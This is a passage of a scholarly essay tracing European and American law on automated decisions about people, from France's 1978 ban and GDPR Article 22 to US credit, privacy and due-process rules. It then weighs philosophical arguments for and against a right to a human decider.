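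The Commission's reasons had shifted too. It argued that powerful public and private institutions held extensive profiles of individuals, and that if they based a decision solely on someone's "data shadow", that person would lose the ability to influence it. This argument depends more on the applicant being heard than on the decision-maker being humane. The French commission of 1975 had made a similar point about powerful institutions when it warned that computers would worsen inequality, because the state, banks and large firms were best placed to use them.

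In 1992 the European Parliament amended the draft to allow automated assessments in some circumstances, for instance if the person had asked for or consented to one. In exchange, it gave people the right to learn and challenge "the information and arguments" behind an automated result that went against them. This right could have helped a refused loan applicant more than a human signature on the decision. She could have argued that the bank had her income wrong, or that it gave too much weight to an old debt.

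Later that year the Commission produced an amended proposal, which kept the idea of exceptions but rejected consent as one of them. A contract or a law could justify an automated decision, with safeguards. The Commission also gave a new reason for the rule. It feared that misuse of data processing in decisions might become a major problem, because a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Djeffal points out that this wording implies that the problem had not yet arrived and that some uses of data processing in decisions were legitimate.

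A bigger difficulty is that the reason and the rule don't match. The Commission described automation bias, in which an official sees a score and defers to it. On the face of it, that official has made the decision, yet the proposal covered only decisions based "solely" on automatic processing. The French sentence about courts would have dealt with the deferential official, because it ruled out a profile even as part of the basis for a decision. Under the European text, whether the rule covered that official depended on how a court might later interpret "solely".

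### Article 15

The national governments then took up the proposal in the Council. They reportedly disagreed over whether to have any rule on automated decisions, but they kept one, and it became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if the decision was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

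This was broader than the 1992 proposal in two respects. The decision no longer had to be adverse, as long as it had legal effects or significantly affected the person. The processing also no longer had to define a personality profile, and the text now mentioned creditworthiness, so nobody needed to argue that a credit score describes someone's personality.

The safeguards became weaker, however. Under the 1992 text, they "must include" arrangements that let people defend their point of view, but the 1995 text gave such arrangements only as an example of a suitable safeguard. Article 15 omitted Parliament's proposed right to challenge the machine's arguments, although another article let people ask about the logic involved.

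Under the directive's exception for contracts, a bank could let a computer approve a loan without further safeguards, because the applicant got what she asked for. The bank could also let a computer refuse the loan, as long as it had suitable measures to protect her interests, such as a way for her to put her side. The French law of 1978, by contrast, had ruled out a refusal based solely on a computer profile.

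Still, the directive extended the rule to every country in the Union. States had previously needed to legislate to restrict automated decisions, but now, as Djeffal notes, member states had to legislate to make exceptions.

### Profiling comes and goes

Almost twenty years passed before European institutions began discussing a replacement. By then the fashionable word was profiling, which roughly means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Council of Europe had issued a recommendation on it in 2010. The Commission's 2012 draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made profiling the subject of the rule. The draft allowed individual consent as an exception, which the Commission had refused to do twenty years earlier. It also tightened the rules for certain categories of personal data and proposed to exclude children from profiling.

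The European Parliament's 2014 version went much further, giving people a general right to object to profiling. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and it had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. Djeffal calls this stricter than the French law. It was stricter than the French rule for officials and companies, but not the rule for courts, which had barred profiles from being even a minor part of the basis for a decision.

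The word "predominantly" would have addressed the worry raised in 1992. If a clerk approved whatever the score suggested, the decision would still have rested predominantly on the machine, even though a person was involved. The law would have required banks and regulators to work out how much of a decision came from the score, although that is hard to measure.

Parliament, Commission and Council negotiated a compromise, which became Article 22 of the GDPR in 2016. It dropped the word "predominantly", the compulsory human assessment and the explanation that went with it. The rule now covered automated decisions rather than profiling, which the text mentions only as one form of automated processing. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is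 necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Further limits apply to sensitive data.

Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Parliament's draft would have involved a human before the decision took effect, whereas these safeguards let the machine decide first and bring in a human if the person affected asks. In Baum and Laux's terms, the human has moved from the gate to the corrective role.

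The final text also dropped a condition from Article 15, which had applied only to processing that evaluated personal aspects. Some commentators want to read that condition back into Article 22, which would make it a narrow rule about profiling. Djeffal prefers the broader reading and argues that Article 22 imposes a duty about design, since it requires measures to protect people's "rights and freedoms" as well as their legitimate interests. On this view, an organisation must work out which measures would protect people from its particular system, not just adopt the listed safeguards. Independent oversight might sometimes be more suitable than an explanation, for example where an explanation would show tax cheats how to avoid detection. This reading fits the open wording well, but it would be demanding for organisations that would prefer a fixed list.

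Over forty years, an almost unqualified ban became a conditional permission. Djeffal connects this with a change in how lawmakers saw the technology. The drafters of the GDPR were regulating systems that already existed, and they expected some of them to be useful. In 2012 the Commission was also trying to promote a common market and did not want to obstruct new services. The rule may change again, as the Commission proposed in 2025 to reword Article 22.

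### How European is the rule?

The Council of Europe followed only in 2018, when it agreed a modernised version of Convention 108. This gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It does not specify that a human must consider those views, and in 2020 it did not yet bind any state.

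Djeffal also compared the laws of countries outside the EU that had joined the original convention, and found no common pattern. Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule on automated decisions. Albania, Armenia and Monaco, among others, had provisions close to the 1995 directive, while Liechtenstein and Mauritius had copied Article 22. Argentina, Morocco and Senegal followed the older French approach and banned such decisions. Morocco and Senegal also kept the separate rule for courts, which excludes decision support and was never adopted by the EU. Uruguay's wording seems to go further, excluding decision support from any decision with legal effects. By 2020, some of the strictest versions of the rule were in Africa and South America.

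The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection act in 1970, but neither that act nor the first German federal one covered automated decisions. Vitalis surveyed foreign laws in 1976 and found that they protected only privacy. Jones's contrast between a European right to a human and an American trust in automation therefore describes the law after 1995 much better than it describes a long-standing European culture. Most member states adopted the rule because a directive required it, and some of their governments had doubts. But the rule had gained supporters of its own by 2014, when the European Parliament tried to strengthen it, and that attempt had little to do with French influence.

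Although France barred computers from judging people in 1978, automation grew there afterwards, as Kayser-Bril describes in *France*, a country survey for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. The state put up about fifty automatic speed cameras in 2003 and later had about 4,500, which recorded more than 17 million offences a year. A 2015 law allowed the intelligence services to use algorithms to search internet traffic for signs of terrorism, and the first of these "black boxes" went into operation in 2017. The ban, originally Article 2, became Article 10, which was slightly weaker and had several exceptions.

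The 1978 law was narrower than the unconditional ban on automated decisions that Kayser-Bril describes. A speed camera measures a car's speed and applies a fixed limit, without defining the driver's personality. The commission of 1975 would probably have counted the fine among the decisions that are automatic anyway. The millions of fines are therefore weak evidence that France abandoned its principle, and better evidence that a principle about profiles allows a great deal of automation.

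University admissions are a harder case. In 2018 France let universities turn applicants down and introduced an online platform, Parcoursup, to match students with places. The government published the matching code but not the code that sorted applicants, which observers believed used personal data to help universities select students. Since 2017 French authorities had been required to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and to release its rules on request. The law that created Parcoursup exempted the platform from this requirement. Elsewhere the requirement had little practical effect. A year after it came into force, journalists looked for cases in which an authority had complied and found none. The 1975 commission had asked the builders of planning models for much the same openness.

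The attitude of 1978 has lasted better in consumer credit. Kayser-Bril reports that nobody in France may sell an individual's credit score, and that the CNIL prevents lenders from fully automating credit scoring. In one ruling, it required companies to check manually before adding anyone to a list of bad payers.

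## Why did the United States choose accuracy and equal treatment over a human decider?

American companies routinely sell credit scores, and Congress has regulated the files behind them since 1970. Its early laws covered the information that a lender or agency used and the grounds for refusing credit. They gave people several rights, but not the right to have a human make the decision.

### The credit file

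The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 was the first federal law on companies that collect information about consumers and sell it to lenders, insurers and employers. Some of that information was gossip that investigators gathered by interviewing a person's neighbours, friends and associates about her character and "mode of living". An insurer could turn her down because of what one of them had said. In the law's opening findings, Congress asked these companies for fairness, impartiality and respect for privacy, and warned that inaccurate reports harm the banking system (Federal Trade Commission, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, as amended, 2018).

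Under the 1970 act, a lender who refused credit because of a report had to tell the applicant and name the credit bureau that supplied it. She could then learn what was in her file, except for medical information and the names of people investigators had interviewed. If she disputed an entry, the bureau had to investigate it and delete whatever it could not verify. If they still disagreed, she could add a short statement, which the bureau had to include or summarize in later reports. Most damaging entries expired after seven years.

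Applicants had only limited access to their files. Bureau staff read the file aloud, and the applicant could neither see it nor take a copy, according to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee understood that bureaus tended to disclose less when a file held more damaging material.

Congress later strengthened these rights. Under the current U.S. Code, a lender that relies on a report must also disclose the credit score it used, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report. The refusal notice must state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. Formally, the lender decides, even if its computer rejects everyone below a cut-off. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, has held that producing the score can itself be the decision.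 The American rights help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt, but they do little for someone whose file is correct and who wants to explain to a person that she fell behind while she was ill.

### Five principles for records

The HEW committee wanted similar rules for every computer system that held personal data. Its chairman was Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and its members included two law professors, two state legislators, a savings and loan executive and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The committee proposed five principles, which became known as fair information practices. No record system should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organisation uses it, and to correct mistakes. They should also be able to stop data collected for one purpose from being used for another without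 their consent. An organisation should make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

Each organisation would also have to name one person directly responsible for the system, so that a dissatisfied member of the public could go to someone with authority. That person would be in charge of the records but wouldn't have to decide anyone's case.

The committee recognised the risks of computers. One of its examples was the National Driver Register, which let states check whether another state had withdrawn an applicant's driving licence. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, and manual screening cut them to about 500. About a quarter of those were still wrong, so some 125 people a day might have to prove that they had never had a licence withdrawn. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

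HEW also warned of "statistical stereotyping", in which an organisation assumes that a member of a high-risk group will behave as the group does on average. This is close to the French fear of profiles, but HEW proposed a different remedy, which was for the organisation to tell people about the label and let them contest it. The committee conceded that a person acting alone could find this difficult.

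The committee came closest to asking for a human decider when it discussed a medical database on an Indian reservation. A patient arrives with a scratched wrist and blames a rusty nail, but the record shows earlier treatment for an emotional disorder. A clinician can judge whether the injury was an accident. The committee wondered whether people in other settings could count on someone equally well trained to make such judgements, but its recommendations didn't address this.

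The idea was available in America. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks computers ought not to do even if they can. But the committee had defined its problem as one of records. It took privacy to mean that people and organisations should share control over what a record contained and who used it. The committee also saw no sign of a computer that could take over anything it had not been programmed to, and worried more about the technicians who ran the machines.

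The French commission of 1975 likewise left a ban on automated decisions out of its main proposals, but the French government put one in its bill the following year. The two countries' expert bodies therefore differed less on this point than their laws later did. The experts differed more over enforcement. The French commission wanted an independent supervisory body, while the Americans thought a single federal regulator would be costly and lack public support, and preferred to let people sue.

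Congress wrote much of the report into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. People can see their records, ask for corrections and file a statement if the agency refuses. They can also go to court. An agency that uses a record to make a decision about someone must keep it accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. The Justice Department's *The Privacy Act of 1974* defines the people who have these rights as citizens and permanent residents. A veteran who is refused a benefit can therefore demand the file used in the decision and have a wrong date of service corrected, but the act doesn't entitle him to have a person consider his case.

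### Statistically sound scores

The case against human deciders was strongest in lending. In 1972 a national commission on consumer finance heard that lenders treated single women as worse risks than single men, made women reapply for credit when they married, and ignored some or all of a wife's income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

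The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they define a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and the loan. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be designed for a legitimate business purpose, using data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its builders must validate it by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. Everything else counts as a judgmental system, including a loan officer's opinion or an untested formula. The ban on discrimination covers both kinds, according to the official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

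The definition had a narrow purpose. According to BankersOnline, a trade publication, the drafters wanted to settle how a scoring system could consider an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that, under the resulting rules, no scoring system may consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A validated system may use age as a predictive factor, but may not mark down people aged 62 or over for being old. A loan officer who relies on judgement has less freedom, and may consider age only where it bears on something else, such as whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

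On this point, American regulators trusted a tested formula more than they trusted a person, which supports Jones's contrast better than anything in the Privacy Act does. But they trusted the formula only if it predicted repayment and continued to do so. The French ban of 1978 prohibited refusals based solely on a computer profile, even if the profile had a good record of prediction.

The 1976 amendments also gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, the lender's letter has to name the main factors, such as a short time in the applicant's job or too much existing debt. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, and the letter partly fills the justificatory one without a human. The applicant learns why she was refused and may spot an error, but the lender doesn't have to consider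 her reply.

A formula can also pass the statistical tests and still perpetuate past discrimination. It is based on data about past credit applicants, and lenders have repayment records only for those they approved. Leaving sex out of the formula doesn't remove factors correlated with it, such as occupation.

### Mechanical objectivity

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to rules and numbers when outsiders distrust them and can challenge their decisions. He calls this approach "mechanical objectivity", which means following fixed rules that leave little room for personal judgement. Secure experts, he argues, seldom choose to work this way.

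Porter writes that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and one of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From 1936, Congress required the benefits of flood control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, and under this pressure the calculations became more uniform and detailed. French state engineers also made calculations, but they belonged to a respected elite and could use their discretion in interpreting the results.

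An American loan officer in 1977 was similarly exposed, because a woman he refused could demand reasons and sue, and he might have to show that her sex had played no part. A score calculated the same way for everyone was easier to defend than his impression of her. Jacques Thyraud, whose report set out the reasons for the French ban, had feared this "flight from responsibility". In America, relying on a score was attractive because it kept the loan officer's prejudices out of the decision.

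Porter's theory explains the appeal of scoring without assuming that Americans especially admired computers. It is only part of the explanation, though. Porter wrote mostly about public works, accounting and insurance, and lenders also had financial reasons to use scoring: it was cheap and could cut their losses. Regulation B counts both among the legitimate reasons for building a system.

### Tables and scores in court

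American courts accepted standardised decisions before computers made many of them. Until 1978, the Social Security Administration often relied on vocational experts to testify about whether a person who claimed disability benefits could do some other job. Critics complained that similar claimants got different answers. The agency replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables, nicknamed "the grid". An official looks up the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience in the tables and finds a result of "disabled" or "not disabled".

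Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for benefits in 1979. A hearing officer found that she could still do light work, which made her "not disabled" under the grid. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to name particular jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the agency. The law required an individual decision, but the number of suitable jobs in the national economy doesn't vary from one claimant to the next, so the agency could settle that question once by a general rule. Campbell had received a hearing about her own abilities, and she could have argued that the grid didn't fit her.

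The grid was a printed table, and a person supplied everything that went into it. Even so, the Court had accepted that a rule could determine the last step of an individual decision if the claimant could contest the earlier steps, which is much the same arrangement as in the credit laws.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) tested whether a judge could use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores, that they described a group rather than him, and that the program used his sex as a factor.

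The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's arguments but set conditions on the use of the score. It said he could check the inputs, because they came from public records and his own answers. This applied the remedy of the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to a criminal court. The court also allowed the score to include sex because doing so made the predictions more accurate. Regulation B, by contrast, bars sex from a credit score however well it predicts. Accuracy and equal treatment are therefore separate aims, and when they conflicted, American law favoured equal treatment in lending and accuracy in sentencing.

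Under these conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score rests on group data, that nobody had completed a validation for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggested the tool might rate minority offenders too high. Huq concludes that there "must be a human judge in the loop", but applies the ruling to bail, although the case concerned sentencing. On paper, the rule goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it limits tools that support a human's decision as well as solely automated decisions.

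### Hearings and verification

*Goldberg v. Kelly* can't be an American borrowing from Europe, as the more recent *Loomis* could be, because the Supreme Court decided it in 1970, months before Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act and eight years before the French ban. New York City had been stopping people's welfare payments and offering a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, and that recipients must be able to speak in person and question hostile witnesses. The person who decides must be impartial, rely on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. The Court thought written objections were inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively, and it didn't want a caseworker to present their side for them.

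The *Goldberg* opinion even appeals to the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders", the value Jones finds on the European side. The timing also favoured the recipient, whose payments continued until a person had heard the case, whereas the GDPR's human intervention can come after the machine has decided.

*Goldberg* does not overturn the contrast, because it is limited in two ways. First, it rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not banks. Second, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, after weighing the claimant's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra procedure and the cost to the government. Under that approach, a hearing is justified mainly by the mistakes it prevents, which brings the reason for holding one back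 towards accuracy.

Criminal trials are an older counterexample. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury, which guarantees human deciders in some of the gravest decisions a state makes about a person. The Supreme Court has used that right to stop judges from finding certain facts themselves. Huq points out that a right that keeps a judge from replacing a jury should also keep a machine from doing so.

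Congress came closer to regulating automated decisions directly in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Agencies had begun comparing lists by computer to catch people drawing benefits improperly. HEW itself started checking welfare rolls against the federal payroll in 1977. The law's definition of a matching programme, in the Justice Department's *Privacy Act*, includes computerised comparisons meant to check whether people qualify for federal benefits or to recover money from them.

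Under the 1988 act, an agency may not cut or refuse benefits because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. If the match concerns money, the agency must check how much there is, whether the person could use it, and when. For example, if a computer finds a bank account in the name of a woman on benefits, the agency has to find out whether the money is hers to use or is, say, her daughter's savings.

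In practice, this usually means that an investigator must confirm the facts before the agency can act, but needn't consider whether the woman deserves the benefit. Congress confirmed this emphasis on accuracy in 1990, when it let agencies skip verification for some kinds of data if an internal board had a high degree of confidence that they were accurate. A right based on dignity would still apply when the data were accurate.

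### Couplers, cameras and calls

In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, two years before drawing the contrast with Europe, Jones (2015) collected American rules that don't suggest steady trust in machines. Jones argued that lawmakers tend to respond to trouble by simply adding a person or removing one, and that this often defeats their purpose.

The earliest case is the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers on railway freight cars to protect the workers who joined the cars. In 1894, one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones blames Congress for ignoring how people worked around the new equipment, but these figures can't establish that because they include accidents unrelated to coupling. Congress did take people out of the loop, but it did so for safety, and couplers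 don't make decisions about people.

Traffic cameras are more relevant, since a ticket is a decision about a person. Some states let cameras enforce the law with no officer present, often with lower penalties. When Jones wrote, Nevada allowed the cameras only in an officer's hands or in a police vehicle or building. France also relies on such cameras, although it is wary of automated judgements. Jones also cites an experiment in automating traffic law, in which the number and type of tickets varied significantly. Even with a speed limit, a programmer must make choices, such as how long a driver must exceed it before the computer issues a second ticket.

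American law treats a phone call from a machine as more intrusive than one from a person. A campaign volunteer may dial a voter's mobile phone by hand, but an automated political call to the same phone requires the voter's prior consent. The appeals judge Frank Easterbrook explained that a human caller would realise that a number now belonged to someone else, while a dialling machine would keep calling. In cases about government searches, Jones finds that courts tend to assume the reverse, that a machine gathering data does not invade anyone's privacy until a person looks at the results, though the law on that point is unsettled.

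None of this was about refusing someone a loan or a job, so it is weak evidence against Jones's later, narrower claim about data protection. But it does make that claim hard to treat as describing a general American attitude to automation.

### How far the contrast holds

Jones's contrast fits private decisions best. Between 1970 and 1976, Congress gave American consumers rights against lenders and credit bureaus that were more detailed on scoring than anything in French law, but it never required a human to decide. Federal regulators even gave lenders more freedom when they used a validated formula than when they relied on a loan officer. The contrast is much weaker for government decisions. *Goldberg*, the jury and the matching law all give people a role before a record has consequences, and state lawmakers have more recently taken up human review.

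The phrase "celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers", from Jones's summary of the American approach, also overstates the enthusiasm. The HEW committee distrusted large record systems, and the regulators who accepted credit scoring required statistical tests of it. Distrust of loan officers, neighbours and inconsistent experts explains more of this history than faith in computers. "Choose" may also be too strong a word. The HEW committee considered and rejected a central regulator, but its recommendations neither propose nor reject a right to a human decision. Congress was trying to fix bad files and discrimination, and a human decider was not an obvious remedy for either.

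There is still a serious argument for leaving out a human decider. Jones objects that if individuals can opt out of a system that processes everyone else, the system no longer treats people equally, and those who have always received favours may receive them again. The GDPR's safeguards are open to this objection because applicants must ask for them. A confident applicant with a lawyer in the family is more likely to ask than one who assumes the bank must be right.

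In the late 1970s, people's rights depended heavily on the kind of decision. An American woman whose application a bank had refused could get the bank's reasons, correct her credit file and sue for discrimination, but she could not insist that a person consider her application. France banned refusals based solely on a computer profile, but the ban did not include a right to a hearing. An American welfare recipient did have that right, and could put her case in person to an impartial official before the city stopped her payments.

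## Is it wrong for a machine alone to decide about a person?

A woman applies to a public agency for help with her rent. A program compares her income with the legal limit, finds that she earns too much and sends her a refusal letter. A careful official applying the same rules would also have turned her down. But the letter gives no reasons, and nobody at the agency has opened her file.

The machine hasn't made a mistake, so the usual complaint about machines doesn't apply. If the agency has still wronged her, the wrong must lie in how it decided. Many governments seem to think that is possible. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed some form of right to have a person review important automated decisions and make the final decision. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least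 four justifications for such a right, and not all of them support her complaint.

### Being heard

One justification for involving a person rests on two premises. An institution owes people a chance to give their side before it does something serious to them, and giving your side means addressing someone who can understand it, including anything the form has no box for. If no program can understand in that way, a person must hear them.

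The claim about programs is weaker now that a language model can read a letter about an illness and respond to every point in it. Defenders of the argument must therefore use "understand" to mean something more, such as knowing from experience what it is like to be ill or short of money for rent.

They also have to explain what the hearing is for. Often it is for catching errors. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one caught the error until one conscientious person checked. The woman who earns too much has no such error to reveal. Huq argues that where the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, an unexpected fact can't change the result, whoever hears it.

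Huq doubts that individual review is the right remedy even for people like Taylor. Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them, and which they do more often is an empirical question. Appeals, like the GDPR's safeguards, favour people confident enough to ask, and some of those people will win when they should have lost. In a welfare programme, that takes money from someone who needs it. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq similarly argues that individual appeals over school grades would tend to make the results more regressive, even if the algorithm was error-prone. This objection is weaker if an agency has somebody look at every refusal, although that costs more.

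Another view is that the agency owes the woman a hearing even if it can't change anything, because listening to her shows respect. Huq replies that a hearing may not feel respectful. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger can go through your failings, perhaps dislike you, and rank you within minutes. Some claimants might prefer a machine's indifference. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is little more than "an aesthetic preference", which today's children may not share.

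The evidence for Huq's view is mixed at best. *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, a newsletter article, mentions research in which people regarded human judges as fairer than AI ones, though people who have queued for hours to see a caseworker at a benefits office might answer differently. The prediction about children is also less reassuring than it sounds. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI judging to shift what people value in a court from discretionary moral judgement towards "codified justice". If they are right, a later generation would be comfortable with machines partly because machines had changed its values, so its comfort would be weak evidence that nothing had been lost.

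### Being treated as a type

Another argument is that the state should act against someone only because of her own actions or traits. A decision based on a statistical score treats her as a specimen of a group, which the HEW committee warned against as "statistical stereotyping". Huq connects this idea with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and with a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked aircraft.

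The argument does not help the woman, because the program used her own income and no statistics. It applies better to someone refused a loan, but Huq points out that even there people and machines differ less than the argument requires. A program can consider evidence about the individual, and a loan officer's experience consists largely of generalisations about earlier customers. Governments also rely on population data when they require everyone to wear seat belts, and few people feel insulted by this.

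Huq does find one place where the kind of evidence matters, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have seen that, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Group statistics are like the owner's evidence. They may be good enough to predict who will repay a loan, but they are a poor basis for finding that a particular claimant committed fraud, because the finding would have been the same if she had been honest.

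Punishing people on their group's record doesn't deter anyone, since behaving well makes no difference. Huq treats this as the state's problem more than the individual's, which seems to underrate the individual's complaint. A claimant accused of fraud because of her group's record can object that nothing she did could have cleared her.

### Changing places

Both of these arguments become weaker as machines improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) looked for an argument that would not. They accept that machines may come to outperform human experts, and they base the case for human judges on democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be exposed to the effects of such judgements themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant next year, which gives judging a "there but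 for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. A machine isn't exposed in this way, because nobody can imprison or evict it. They conclude that a machine shouldn't judge people, however accurate it is, and add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that this exposure makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. In his article, Huq had already dismissed mercy as a basis for a right, because mercy is by definition something no one is entitled to. That doesn't quite answer them, because a defendant may have a right to a judge capable of mercy without having a right to mercy itself.

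*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) makes a more damaging reply, arguing that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves and that AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, if exposure matters because it restrains cruelty, strict limits on sentences might restrain a machine just as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that equality between judge and judged is valuable in itself, but their argument then rests on an intuition that only some readers will share.

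Human officials are not all equally exposed to the kinds of decisions they make. A juror picked at random is a plausible stand-in for the defendant, but a senior official on a secure salary is unlikely ever to need help with the rent, although the law would treat that official in the same way if it happened. The argument also applies only where a decision requires judgement, and applying an income limit requires almost none. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want to preserve certain spheres of human judgement, with the criminal jury as their main example, and could probably accept a machine refusing the woman help with her rent. If anyone ought to be able to change places with her, it is the legislators who set the limit.

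### Answering for the reasons

The justification that best fits her case concerns the letter's lack of reasons. Anyone who uses power over a person needs reasons for it, and someone has to give those reasons, defend them and admit when they are bad. A program can print a paragraph that reads like a reason, but it can't be embarrassed or lose its job if the reason is bad. So a person must answer for the decision. French legislators had a similar worry in the 1970s, that officials would hide behind the computer.

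This argument contains two demands, and an agency could meet one without the other. It could explain every refusal automatically without making anyone answerable, or it could name a responsible official who has no idea how the program works. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, traces the demand for explanation to a worry that when an agency uses complex, probabilistic methods, the chain between the known facts and the official action may be incomplete. It adds that some decisions are too simple to need much explanation. A driver caught on video going through a red light needs only a short description of what happened. The rent refusal is nearly as simple, and because one sentence giving the woman's income and the limit would have been enough, its absence is hard to excuse.

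In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base a right to an explanation from businesses on trust. They reject the idea that people consent to the use of their data once and for all, particularly when a company later uses the data for another purpose. Their argument would require a company to explain its decisions, but not to have a human make them.

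Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation, and legislatures don't have to justify statutes that change people's lives. Huq also argues that a program's decisions do have reasons behind them, because its designers chose its aims and data for reasons. That may be true, but it still leaves the woman without an explanation of the decision about her.

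Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, adds that even honest and capable judges don't give the explanations that critics demand of machines, ones that match how the decision was really made. Cox argues that judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts, and that a rational response to this uncertainty won't produce such an explanation.

Suppose a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that fairness requires enforcing a benefits deadline strictly, and 40 percent likely that it requires excusing people who were ill. Suppose also that wrongly excusing someone does one unit of harm and wrongly refusing someone does ten. The expected harm of leniency is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of strictness is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The judge therefore excuses a claimant who was ill, even though the judge still thinks the strict view is more likely to be right. A written opinion defending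 leniency as the correct reading of the law would not describe that reasoning.

### A better decision

Huq wants to replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Regulators and courts would enforce the right by testing the system as a whole, so that fixing one fault would help everyone the fault affected. Huq limits the proposal to the state's high-volume decisions, and excludes those that involve moral judgement or have nothing measurable to predict.

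Insisting that people make the decisions can lead to worse results, as it did in Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city stopped using a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese supports Huq and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right, especially where the human alternative is perfunctory or takes years.

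Cox's example is also a problem for this side. A right to a better decision assumes that somebody knows what would count as better. Building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, and designers who simply pick the view they find likeliest would enforce the deadline on everyone, which has more than six times the expected harm of leniency. Careful designers could avoid this by calculating the expected harm themselves and programming leniency. But they have to notice that they are unsure, and a fixed objective can prevent the machine from reconsidering later.

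Huq's right would also be difficult for one person to use. The woman can see only her own letter, and showing that a program is badly calibrated takes data on thousands of other people's cases. She would depend on an auditor or a campaign group to make the complaint. If the program were well calibrated, Huq would have little basis for thinking she had been wronged, except perhaps that due process entitled her to a reason.

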